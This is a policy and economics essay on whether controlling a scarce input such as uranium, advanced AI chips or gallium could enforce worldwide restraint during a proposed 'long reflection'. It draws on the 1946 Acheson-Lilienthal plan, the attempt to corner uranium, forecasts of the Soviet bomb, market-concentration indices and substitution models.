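# What makes control of a scarce input able to enforce restraint

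## What it means to enforce restraint by controlling an input

Some activities need a material, machine or service that only a few suppliers can provide. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI system needs thousands of advanced chips. Whoever can withhold such an input can stop the activity without watching everyone who might attempt it. Governments have used this power mostly for narrow purposes, such as slowing a rival's weapons programme. A far more ambitious use would be to keep a whole civilization from taking irreversible steps until it has had time to decide whether to take them.

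### The long reflection

The case for trying to enforce restraint comes from moral philosophy. William MacAskill, then a philosopher at Oxford, described what he calls the long reflection on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the episode *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and learn far more than it knows today. Then, before settling other stars, perhaps ten billion people would spend tens of thousands of years debating what is actually of value. The reason to wait is that even thoughtful people have made serious moral errors. Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are making errors as bad as Kant's, and a civilization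 that settled the galaxy would spread its errors there. A delay of 10,000 years is very short compared with the billions of years humanity may have ahead of it.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the idea the second stage of a three-stage strategy in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low, then undertake the Long Reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. *What is existential security*, which reprints long passages of the book, includes Ord's calculation that at a steady risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would survive another hundred centuries on average, so even a risk that low is too high to secure its long-term potential. The risk of a ban failing also accumulates. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody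 breaks it irreversibly, the ban has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

Whether control of an input could last through the long reflection depends largely on how long the reflection takes, and its advocates disagree widely. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on an effective altruism discussion site, lists proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. Ord has since explained that he did not mean his figure as an exact proposal. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the general idea, concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people think. It proposes instead that AI systems do much of the thinking, which might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans would in a millennium. Control of an input might last for those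 few years even if it could never last for centuries.

The list of things to hold back is fairly short, and most of ordinary life could go on. MacAskill names settlement of the stars. In another 2018 interview, quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he also calls it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. His general rule is to have "as little locked in as possible". By that rule, the list should also include any AI system powerful enough to take such decisions out of human hands.

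The economist Robin Hanson, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), calls the long reflection spectacularly bad. According to the wiki entry, he and Felix Stocker object that humanity could hardly eliminate existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection is supposed to postpone those decisions. The objection is strongest for enforcement, because an authority powerful enough to stop everyone on Earth from doing something might be very hard to dissolve afterwards.

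### Why look for a means short of world government

Restraint needs enforcement because a single defector can be enough to undo it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of agriculture as an example of a change forced by competition. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Thousands of years later nearly everybody farmed, although hardly anybody would have chosen it. Assadi fears that space settlement could go the same way, with resources going to whoever spends them only on further expansion. He identifies three conditions that could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors.

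World government is the most obvious way to enforce restraint between countries, and the one people fear most. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, discusses it in an essay on slowing AI development. A state can make the companies inside it hold back, but Carlsmith observes that no body does this for countries. He doubts that a global body with a monopoly on violence would be desirable, even if it made AI safer, because of what else could happen once so much power is concentrated. He looks instead to treaties, inspectorates and export controls, and he thinks it helps that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain.

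Controlling an input can make Assadi's second condition less demanding. A treaty against settling space, for example, would need the consent and good faith of nearly two hundred states and of any companies that could reach orbit. But if the activity depends on an input that three or four states can withhold, only those states have to agree and keep agreeing, because no one else can go ahead without it, even if they object.

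### From the input to the response

Suppose a group of states wants nobody to train an AI system above a certain size. Training is the activity, and advanced chips are the input it requires. The controllers are the states and firms that can withhold those chips, and they adopt a rule about who may have them and for what purpose. A developer who wants to train a larger system anyway must find a bypass: smuggle chips, make them in secret, use other hardware, or invent a training method that needs fewer. Somebody has to detect the bypass, and somebody has to respond before the developer finishes, whether by cutting off supplies, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, using force.

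Every link in this chain can fail while the others hold. If the activity does not really need the input, the rule binds nobody. If one controller sells, the refusal of the rest only costs them business. A bypass that nobody notices meets no response, and a response that comes after the system is running is worth little when the step is irreversible. The end of the chain is therefore a race, and the controllers win it only if

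time to notice + time to agree + time to stop < time to build around the control.

Whoever controls an input can use it for denial or for leverage. Denial means withholding the input so that the activity cannot happen. The United States did this after the Second World War with the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which produced the richest uranium ore in the world. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), published in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, recounts that better enrichment techniques had made the West less dependent on the ore, but the United States retained control of the mine to deny the ore to the Soviet Union. Leverage means threatening to withhold the input in order to win a concession. Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953, came close to this, though it took the form of an offer. The United States shared nuclear know-how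 with countries that promised not to pursue weapons, and implied that it would withhold this help from countries that did not.

Neither worked as hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 without Congolese ore, and Summerscales counts France, India and Pakistan among the countries that first accepted peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons. The second failure suggests a general weakness of leverage. The controller must supply the input to reward a concession, and each delivery may leave the recipient less dependent on the next. Leverage might help bring states into an agreement, but a long reflection needs denial because its purpose is to prevent certain things entirely. In the Congo, the United States withheld ore from a rival while continuing to make bombs itself, but a civilization that wants to wait must withhold the input from everyone, including the controllers.

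### The plan of 1946

The first serious plan to control an input aimed to restrain everyone, including the United States. In January 1946 the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority to find a way to control atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was its chief technical adviser and wrote most of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March.

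The committee argued from physics that there could be no bomb without uranium. Atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones combine or very heavy ones split. Combining light nuclei takes temperatures of many millions of degrees, as in the sun, and the committee saw no prospect of sustaining that on Earth. Among the heavy elements, uranium is the only one found in nature in any abundance that can keep a chain reaction going. Thorium, which is slightly more plentiful, can also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The committee added thorium to the controls anyway, in case some uranium escaped them. It wrote that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would have been vastly more difficult if the energy had come from "clay or iron".

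A second argument, from geology, made the task look manageable. Uranium occurs all over the world, but experts at the time believed that rich deposits form only under very special conditions, which would leave inspectors a limited area to survey and control.

The argument from physics held up well. Even the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952 and which does draw on light nuclei, needs a fission explosion to set it off. The argument from geology failed within a decade. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be much more abundant than anyone had thought, and control of the mines was no longer workable. The committee had only wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of validity for "the next decade or two", and expected that adding new materials to a working system would be easier than setting one up. A horizon of a decade or two was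 sensible enough for diplomacy in 1946, but it would be far too short for a reflection that lasts centuries.

The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, with the plants located to keep a balance between nations. The committee had considered leaving such plants in national hands under international inspection, but judged this hopeless because it would breed suspicion and invite deceit. It thought an outright monopoly on everything atomic would be almost as bad, since people would resent it and withdraw their support. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore reserves for the Authority only dangerous activities, defined as those that solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient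 quality and quantity, and building the weapon. Nations and private firms could do the rest, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, under some supervision, operating power stations whose fuel had been treated to make it unsuitable for weapons. The Authority would do its own research so that it could recognize misuse, and any nation that started a dangerous activity would give itself away by doing so. The line between safe and dangerous would need constant re-examination as techniques changed.

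The plan would have given an international body a great deal of power, though only over part of a single industry, and no state ever granted that power. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union refused, and the UN commission handling the matter dissolved in 1949.

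### A world without the chokepoint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a thought experiment, "easy nukes", to ask how much the world has benefited from fissile material being hard to get. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have followed if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

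In Bostrom's scenario, secrecy fails first because Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would also fail, because some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The remaining option is to control the materials, but a modern society cannot give up metal. It could ban glassmaking and confiscate batteries, but shards of glass would lie around for years and some people would hide what they had. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are lost, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance, with anyone who keeps forbidden materials executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

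Bostrom concludes that restricting materials works very well against some dangers but is useless when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places or they are already everywhere when the danger is discovered. He thinks a civilization that wants protection against every such discovery needs both much stronger global governance and policing that can intercept almost any individual. In one version he sketches, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is pushing the world toward such dangers and warns against relying too much on governance. Even so, the thought experiment gives a fair idea of how much a chokepoint helps, since it lets the authorities watch mines and enrichment plants instead of people.

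Controlling a material is also separate from controlling the knowledge of how to use it. If anyone who had the uranium could easily build a bomb, but the uranium remained as hard to get as it is now, secrecy about bomb design would be pointless and control of the material would matter more than ever. The main threat to this kind of control is a discovery that makes the input easier to produce. Bostrom would therefore discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that used less energy or fitted into a smaller building would weaken the barrier.

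### Four properties of computing power and four criteria for restraint

The fullest recent attempt to explain what makes an input governable concerns computing power, or "compute", which some researchers have compared with uranium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that distinguish compute from AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Their list only partly matches what the chain from input to response requires.

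| Property of computing power, after Sastry and colleagues | Nearest requirement for restraint |
|---|---|
| Concentrated supply: a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits | Few producers, all of whom refuse to sell |
| Detectable: large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power | Attempts to get round the control are visible |
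| Excludable: a supplier can keep a physical chip from a particular user | None, since a controlled input is excludable by definition |
| Quantifiable: people can easily measure, report and verify computing power | None, though it helps in writing a rule and in spotting missing stock |
| None of the four | No substitutes, and a need that does not shrink |
| None of the four | A long time to build around the control |

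The two lists serve different purposes. Sastry and colleagues ask how governments could use computing power to see what AI developers are doing, steer resources toward beneficial projects and enforce rules. A regulator who wants to subsidize university research or require reports on large training runs needs to be able to count the chips, but can do these things even if a determined evader could manage without them. A ban that must hold against everybody is more demanding, because it fails if such an evader can do without the chips.

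Their paper does discuss substitutes and build-around time elsewhere. It argues separately that compute is singularly important for the most advanced models. It also lists limits of its approach, including better algorithms and hardware, specialized models that are dangerous but small, and the incentive for others to evade the controls or build their own supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), shows how one weakness leads to another. As the computing power needed for a given capability falls, the chips and electricity involved become harder to detect and harder to keep from people. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took about a hundredth of the computing power of GPT-4. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still come from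 a few large developers as long as greater scale keeps improving results. That is somewhat reassuring to a government worried about whoever is in the lead, but less so during a long reflection, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous even if it is ten years behind the best.

An input that could enforce restraint would have to earn a yes to each of four questions:

1. Do so few producers make the input that all of them could refuse to sell it, and would they all refuse?
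2. Does the activity depend on the input, with no substitute for it and no prospect of needing much less?
3. Would others see an attempt to smuggle the input, produce it in secret or replace it?
4. Would a determined actor take longer to create its own supply or a working substitute than the others would take to notice, agree on what to do and stop it?

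## Few producers, all of whom refuse to sell

When an input has few producers, fewer states must agree to ban its sale, and the ban is easier to keep. Each producer can watch the others, and inspectors have a handful of plants to visit instead of hundreds. When a large producer stops selling, its customers can't replace the supply unless a rival has enough to spare. But the producers must keep refusing to sell year after year, and the ban also fails if a new producer appears that nobody had counted.

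### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each producer's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers with the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal producers. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The economist Albert Hirschman devised the index for a 1945 book on how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain power over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, he wanted to measure the power of nations, although economists now mostly apply the index to firms.

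Gallium, a metal that goes into some chips, is about as concentrated as a market can be. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the supply chain behind AI, gives China 99.0 percent of world production in 2025, Russia 0.7 percent and Japan 0.3 percent:

99.0² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 9,801 + 0.49 + 0.09 ≈ 9,802.

Akimitsu's own figure is 9,804, which differs because of rounding. Copper mining is dispersed. Chile has 23.0 percent, Congo 13.9 and Peru 11.7. Their squared shares add up to 529 + 193 + 137 = 859, and the smaller producers bring the total to 1,206, about what eight equal producers would give.

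Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of AI supply, from the models people use down to the metals in the hardware.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
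| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (one firm) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The products closest to the user are the least concentrated, although they get most of the attention from regulators. The table mixes firms and countries, and choosing one or the other can completely change how concentrated a product appears. Developers of frontier models score only around 490 when counted by firm but about 5,500 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The count by country usually matters more for restraint, since a government that can command its own companies can make them act as a single supplier.

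The index has two weaknesses as a guide to whether a ban would hold. First, small producers barely affect it. A market split between one producer with 90 percent and another with 10 percent scores 8,200. Replacing the smaller producer with ten that have 1 percent each lowers the score only to 8,110, but it raises the number of parties who must refuse to sell from two to eleven. Second, the score depends on how the market is defined. Mertens observes in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that one of a firm's products may be a potent chokepoint while customers can easily replace the others. The index is therefore worth computing only for the exact input the restrained activity needs.

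### Why a higher price is not enough

Producers who control a market can raise the price or withhold the goods. Akimitsu shows why only withholding threatens the makers of AI hardware. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Suppose gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price then adds a tenth of a percent to that cost, a negligible amount. But without gallium, the chip can't be made at any price. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but according to Akimitsu the danger to chipmakers was running out of gallium.

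Every supplier of a cheap but indispensable input is also strongly tempted to sell it secretly, because buyers can afford to pay far more than the normal price. With gallium at a thousandth of a chip's cost, a chipmaker could pay a smuggler a hundred times the normal price and its chips would cost only about 10 percent more.

### Why a small alternative removes much of the power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, economists at Yale, Stanford and Columbia, model how states turn control of supply into power over others. A country that depends on a foreign input will give in to a demand if doing so harms it less than losing the input would. The supplier's power is the difference between what the buyer can achieve with the input and what it can achieve without it, after adjusting its economy as well as it can. Their paper *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) traces the power of large states to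 joint threats, in which a country that disobeys on one matter loses access to many things at once, such as both dollar finance and advanced chips.

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), by the same three economists, gives the simplest version of the formula:

loss to the buyer = β / (σ − 1) × log( 1 / (1 − Ω) )

Here Ω is the share of the buyer's spending that goes on the withheld inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace them, and β describes how output grows when all inputs grow together. The formula holds for σ above 1. At 1 or below, losing any input stops production.

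The important quantity is the share of supply that the controllers do not control. Raising control from 80 to 90 percent halves what is left to the buyer, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent cuts the remainder to a tenth. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the inputs a country buys abroad. When a coalition withholds the share ω that it controls, the effective price of that basket of inputs rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ is the elasticity. With the paper's elasticity for financial services, 1.78, a coalition with half the supply multiplies the price by 2.4, one with 90 percent by 19, and one with 99 percent by more than 360. For manufactured goods, with an elasticity of 6, even 99 percent control multiplies the price by only about 2.5. In both cases, the buyer can reduce the harm by turning to producers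 at home.

Because the controllers' power rises so steeply as they near full control of the market, it also falls steeply when they first lose share. A rival supplier's growth from 1 percent of the market to 10 percent weakens them more than any later gain of the same size. Clayton and colleagues give Russia as an example. After it seized Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which they think helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. China and India also reduced the effect by continuing to buy Russian oil and gas.

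The model describes leverage, and denial is even harder. A country that lost 99 percent of its chips would suffer terribly and might agree to almost anything, but it could still carry out the forbidden project if that needed only the remaining 1 percent. Denial therefore requires the controllers to know the smallest quantity the project needs and to keep the total supply outside their control below it.

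In the model, buyers build alternatives because they expect coercion, so a dominant supplier can gain by credibly limiting what it demands. Controllers who withheld an input only to enforce an agreed restraint, and never to win a trade dispute, would give other countries less reason to develop their own supply.

### How long several suppliers can hold out

Even complete control lasts only as long as every supplier keeps refusing. If each supplier has a 1 percent chance per year of starting to sell, whatever the others do, the chance that all n suppliers keep refusing for T years is 0.99 raised to the power n × T.

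If each of three suppliers independently has a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year, the chance that all three refuse to sell for 50 years is 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. The chance would be 61 percent with one supplier and almost zero with twenty. To give three suppliers a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk for each would have to be about 0.07 percent, or one lapse in roughly 1,400 years. Few states have existed that long, let alone kept to one policy.

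Real suppliers influence one another, and some of this influence helps them keep refusing to sell. When the same events, such as a world war, tempt all of them at once, their lapses cluster and there are fewer separate occasions for failure. If half of each supplier's yearly risk of selling comes from a shared cause that would make all of them sell, the chance that three suppliers all hold out for 50 years rises from 22 percent to about 37 percent. For twenty suppliers, the chance is still only about half a percent. Suppliers can also jointly threaten to cut trade with any government that sells the forbidden input, so that it would lose far more trade than the sale was worth.

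The temptation to sell grows as the ban succeeds, because a supplier who breaks ranks earns the most when everybody else is refusing. A government may also sell first if it suspects that another is preparing to. I expect these pressures to be weaker among three suppliers than among twenty, because three can watch each other closely and none can hope to leave the punishment to somebody else.

The calculation is too pessimistic in treating the first sale as the end of restraint. If the activity needs years of deliveries, the other suppliers may persuade or force the seller to stop in time. But the calculation also assumes that the number of suppliers never grows, and the American attempt to corner uranium failed because new suppliers emerged.

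### The attempt to corner uranium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He wanted to secure ore for the United States and keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. He began by locating it through a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the survey's staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries.

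In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium around the world. The Manhattan Project moved the money through Groves's personal bank account to avoid Congress's attention. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that he had deposited $37.5 million for the Trust by the time he resigned in 1947. In 1945 the Belgian government gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, the rich Congolese mine. The Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed that year to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

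On 3 December 1945 Groves reported the results to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. His letter, printed as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), contains three different answers to the question of how much uranium the Trust controlled:

- 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing it
- 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially, all of it in South Africa, with the other 40 percent in Sweden
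- 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs", with the remaining 65 percent in Russia and Argentina

People remember the first figure, which the Nuclear Museum's account changes to 97 percent of the world's uranium ore. But only the third mattered to a government determined to have a bomb. Groves knew about the difference. He wrote that Russian ore was far inferior and that probably nobody could make it available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and he told Patterson that controlling all of the world's supply was impossible.

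In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under the physicist James Franck had already rejected relying on a monopoly of ore. Their paper, *The "Franck Report"*, points out that the old mines in Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control and that the Soviet Union was known to be mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. It adds that the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and that the chance of so large a country having no large uranium reserves was "too small to serve as a basis for security".

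The Soviet Union started with very little uranium, according to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021). In 1940 its known deposits were scattered and low in grade, and uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. Soviet scientists had accumulated only 1.5 tons by the end of that year. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police then took over the mines and put prisoners to work, but in the spring of 1945 they counted only 430 tons of available ore. Mellor thinks the shortage stalled the bomb programme in the first few years after the war.

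The Soviet Union eased its uranium shortage with ore from territory the Red Army had occupied, since both Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany had substantial deposits. It also mined whatever it could find at home. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the United States had a near-monopoly of ore with at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent. By 1946 the Soviet Union was also mining deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. By 1948 it had enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a bomb.

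The Trust probably raised Stalin's costs and delayed him somewhat. It could not do more, because a share of current output measures what producers find worth mining at today's prices, and Stalin did not need his uranium to be profitable. Akimitsu makes the same point about minerals in general. Geologists count ore as a reserve only if it is profitable to extract at current prices, so reserves grow when prices rise.

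### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Western governments badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb, partly because they thought it was short of ore. Some forecasts gave a date for a bomb, and others gave only the time needed to build one of the plants.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| President Truman | Never | A low opinion of Soviet ability |
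| Groves | 20 years | Soviet industry could not support the work |
| James Rafferty of Union Carbide, June 1945 | At least 10 years for a gas diffusion plant | The filters alone would take five years |
| Franck committee, June 1945 | Other countries may have bombs within 10 years | A monopoly of ore would not stop them |
| Walter Carpenter of DuPont, June 1945 | At least 4 or 5 years for a plutonium plant, given the basic plans | Shortage of skilled labour and production facilities |
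| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probably, mid-1950 at the earliest | American experience and a shortage of ore |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | A shortage of weapons-grade uranium |
| What happened | August 1949, four years after Hiroshima | |

Groves based his own forecast mainly on factories. Houghton (2014) writes in *(W)Archives* that Groves asked American industrialists how quickly the Soviet Union could copy their plants, and that one DuPont official told him the Soviets would not live long enough to build one. In 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. Houghton thinks Groves erred because he expected the Soviet Union to do everything the American way. The Franck committee's forecast, which the Nuclear Museum's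 *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes, was imprecise but correct.

The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts revised it. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The agency acknowledged in the same memorandum that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low, but it only raised the number of bombs it expected and did not change the date. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the date in September 1949, three days before Truman announced that the Soviet test had already taken place.

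The analysts had good evidence that something was wrong. Steury describes reports from a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, that was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was to separate uranium metal from its ore, and there was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors, then dismissed the idea because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". The reserve estimate came from prewar geological surveys. The analysts trusted it more than a source inside the plant, even though wartime aerial photographs supported the source's figures.

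Overconfidence also made the United States slower to prepare. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds that officials let the wartime atomic intelligence organization fall apart and rebuilt it without urgency, because they assumed they had years or even decades. Any controller that believes nobody else can get the input has little reason to look for signs that somebody has.

China's 99 percent of gallium, like the Trust's 97 percent, is a share of current output, and it could prove just as misleading. Gallium has no ore of its own. Producers recover it from bauxite while refining the bauxite into alumina for aluminium, and Akimitsu notes that Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until China sold it more cheaply. According to one assessment that Akimitsu cites,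 the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing is five times current production. Recovering it would require extra equipment in existing plants but no new mines.

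## No substitutes, and a need that does not shrink

Even if every producer refuses to sell an input, the ban fails when people can manage without it. Sometimes another input does the same job. In the Second World War, German factories fitted plain bearings in place of ball bearings. Sometimes people can meet the same need in a different way, as when a country that can no longer import wheat ploughs up its pasture and grows potatoes. Better technique can also get more out of the same amount. In the First World War, British mills got more flour out of each ton of grain, and dockers unloaded ships faster so that the same ships could carry more.

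Controllers can sometimes ban a substitute input too, provided it also has few producers. A new production route is harder to stop because it may use nothing they control. Even fissile material can be made in several ways, since a bomb-maker can breed plutonium in a reactor or perhaps enrich uranium with lasers. Better technique is the hardest to stop because it is knowledge, which nobody can take back once it has spread.

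### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe how easily one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, X is the amount of the controlled input and Z is the amount of everything else. Each is measured against its level before the ban, so all three start at 1. The weight a is the share of X in total cost before the ban. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), where r can't exceed 1. When the elasticity is near zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and when it is large, one input can easily replace the other.

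Suppose the controlled input makes up a tenth of costs (a = 0.1) and the controllers withhold 99 percent of it, so X = 0.01 while Z stays at 1.

At an elasticity of 0.5, r = −1 and Y = 1 / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9) = 1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.09.

At an elasticity of 2, r = 0.5 and Y = (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)² = 0.91² ≈ 0.83.

In both cases the input makes up the same share of costs and is cut by the same amount, but 9 percent of output remains in one case and 83 percent in the other. The table also shows smaller and larger cuts.

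| Elasticity | Output after a 50% cut | Output after a 99% cut | Output after a total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 93% | 63% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 81% |

Losing half of the input reduces output by 6 to 9 percent at every elasticity from 0.5 to 2. The effect of a partial shortage is therefore very weak evidence of what complete denial would do.

People can easily misjudge how replaceable an input is, as Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 shows. Russia had supplied 55 percent of the country's gas, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, defend the much milder forecast they had made with other economists. If gas is 1 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution is only 0.05, a 20 percent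 cut in supply lowers output by 2.7 percent, compared with 20 percent if the elasticity is zero. Russia stopped deliveries through the main pipeline that August. Germany bought gas elsewhere and used about 20 percent less, and its economy shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of the year and then stagnated. The economists were right about a cut of a fifth, but under the same formula and elasticity, a 99 percent cut would leave only about 1.3 percent of output.

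An input can be scarce and expensive but still replaceable. In 1909 BASF wanted to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and the best known catalyst was osmium, a very rare metal. According to Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, the company bought about 100 grams, probably most of the world's supply. Its chemists then ran more than two thousand screening experiments and found that iron with a small additive worked very well. Anyone who had cornered the osmium market would have controlled the process for perhaps a year. Silicon is the opposite case, because most chips depend on it even though, as Akimitsu notes, producers smelt it from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust.

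### Why substitution gets easier with time

A glassworks probably can't switch its furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but it can given enough time, and Moll and colleagues record a German case. Under what economists call the Le Chatelier principle, the elasticity of substitution rises with the time people have to adjust. In the first months a factory has to use the equipment it already owns. Over a few years it can convert or replace that equipment and find new suppliers, and over decades researchers may invent a process that doesn't need the input at all. The long-run elasticity is therefore the one that matters for a long reflection. If the elasticity in the worked example rose from 0.5 to 2 over those decades, the same 99 percent cut would be a nuisance instead of a catastrophe.

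Whole economies also substitute more easily than single factories. When gas became expensive, a German firm that needed ammonia could import it instead of making it from gas, so German industry's total output was affected much less than the output of its chemical plants. This flexibility would be less help to someone evading a worldwide ban, because imports require a seller outside the ban and the forbidden activity is often a single process, such as enriching uranium. For a single process, the low elasticity of a single plant is a better guide than the elasticity of a national economy.

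The economist Tarek Hassan adds another condition in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023). He argues that the forecasts for gas came true because the German government preserved price signals and incentives, and that many governments have not done so.

### Olson on wartime shortages

The American economist Mancur Olson wrote *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) to explain how Britain came through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine, even though it depended on trade more than any other country. According to a column on VoxEU, Olson rejected the idea that some goods are essential and others are not. Even food has many uses that a rich country can give up, so it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury".

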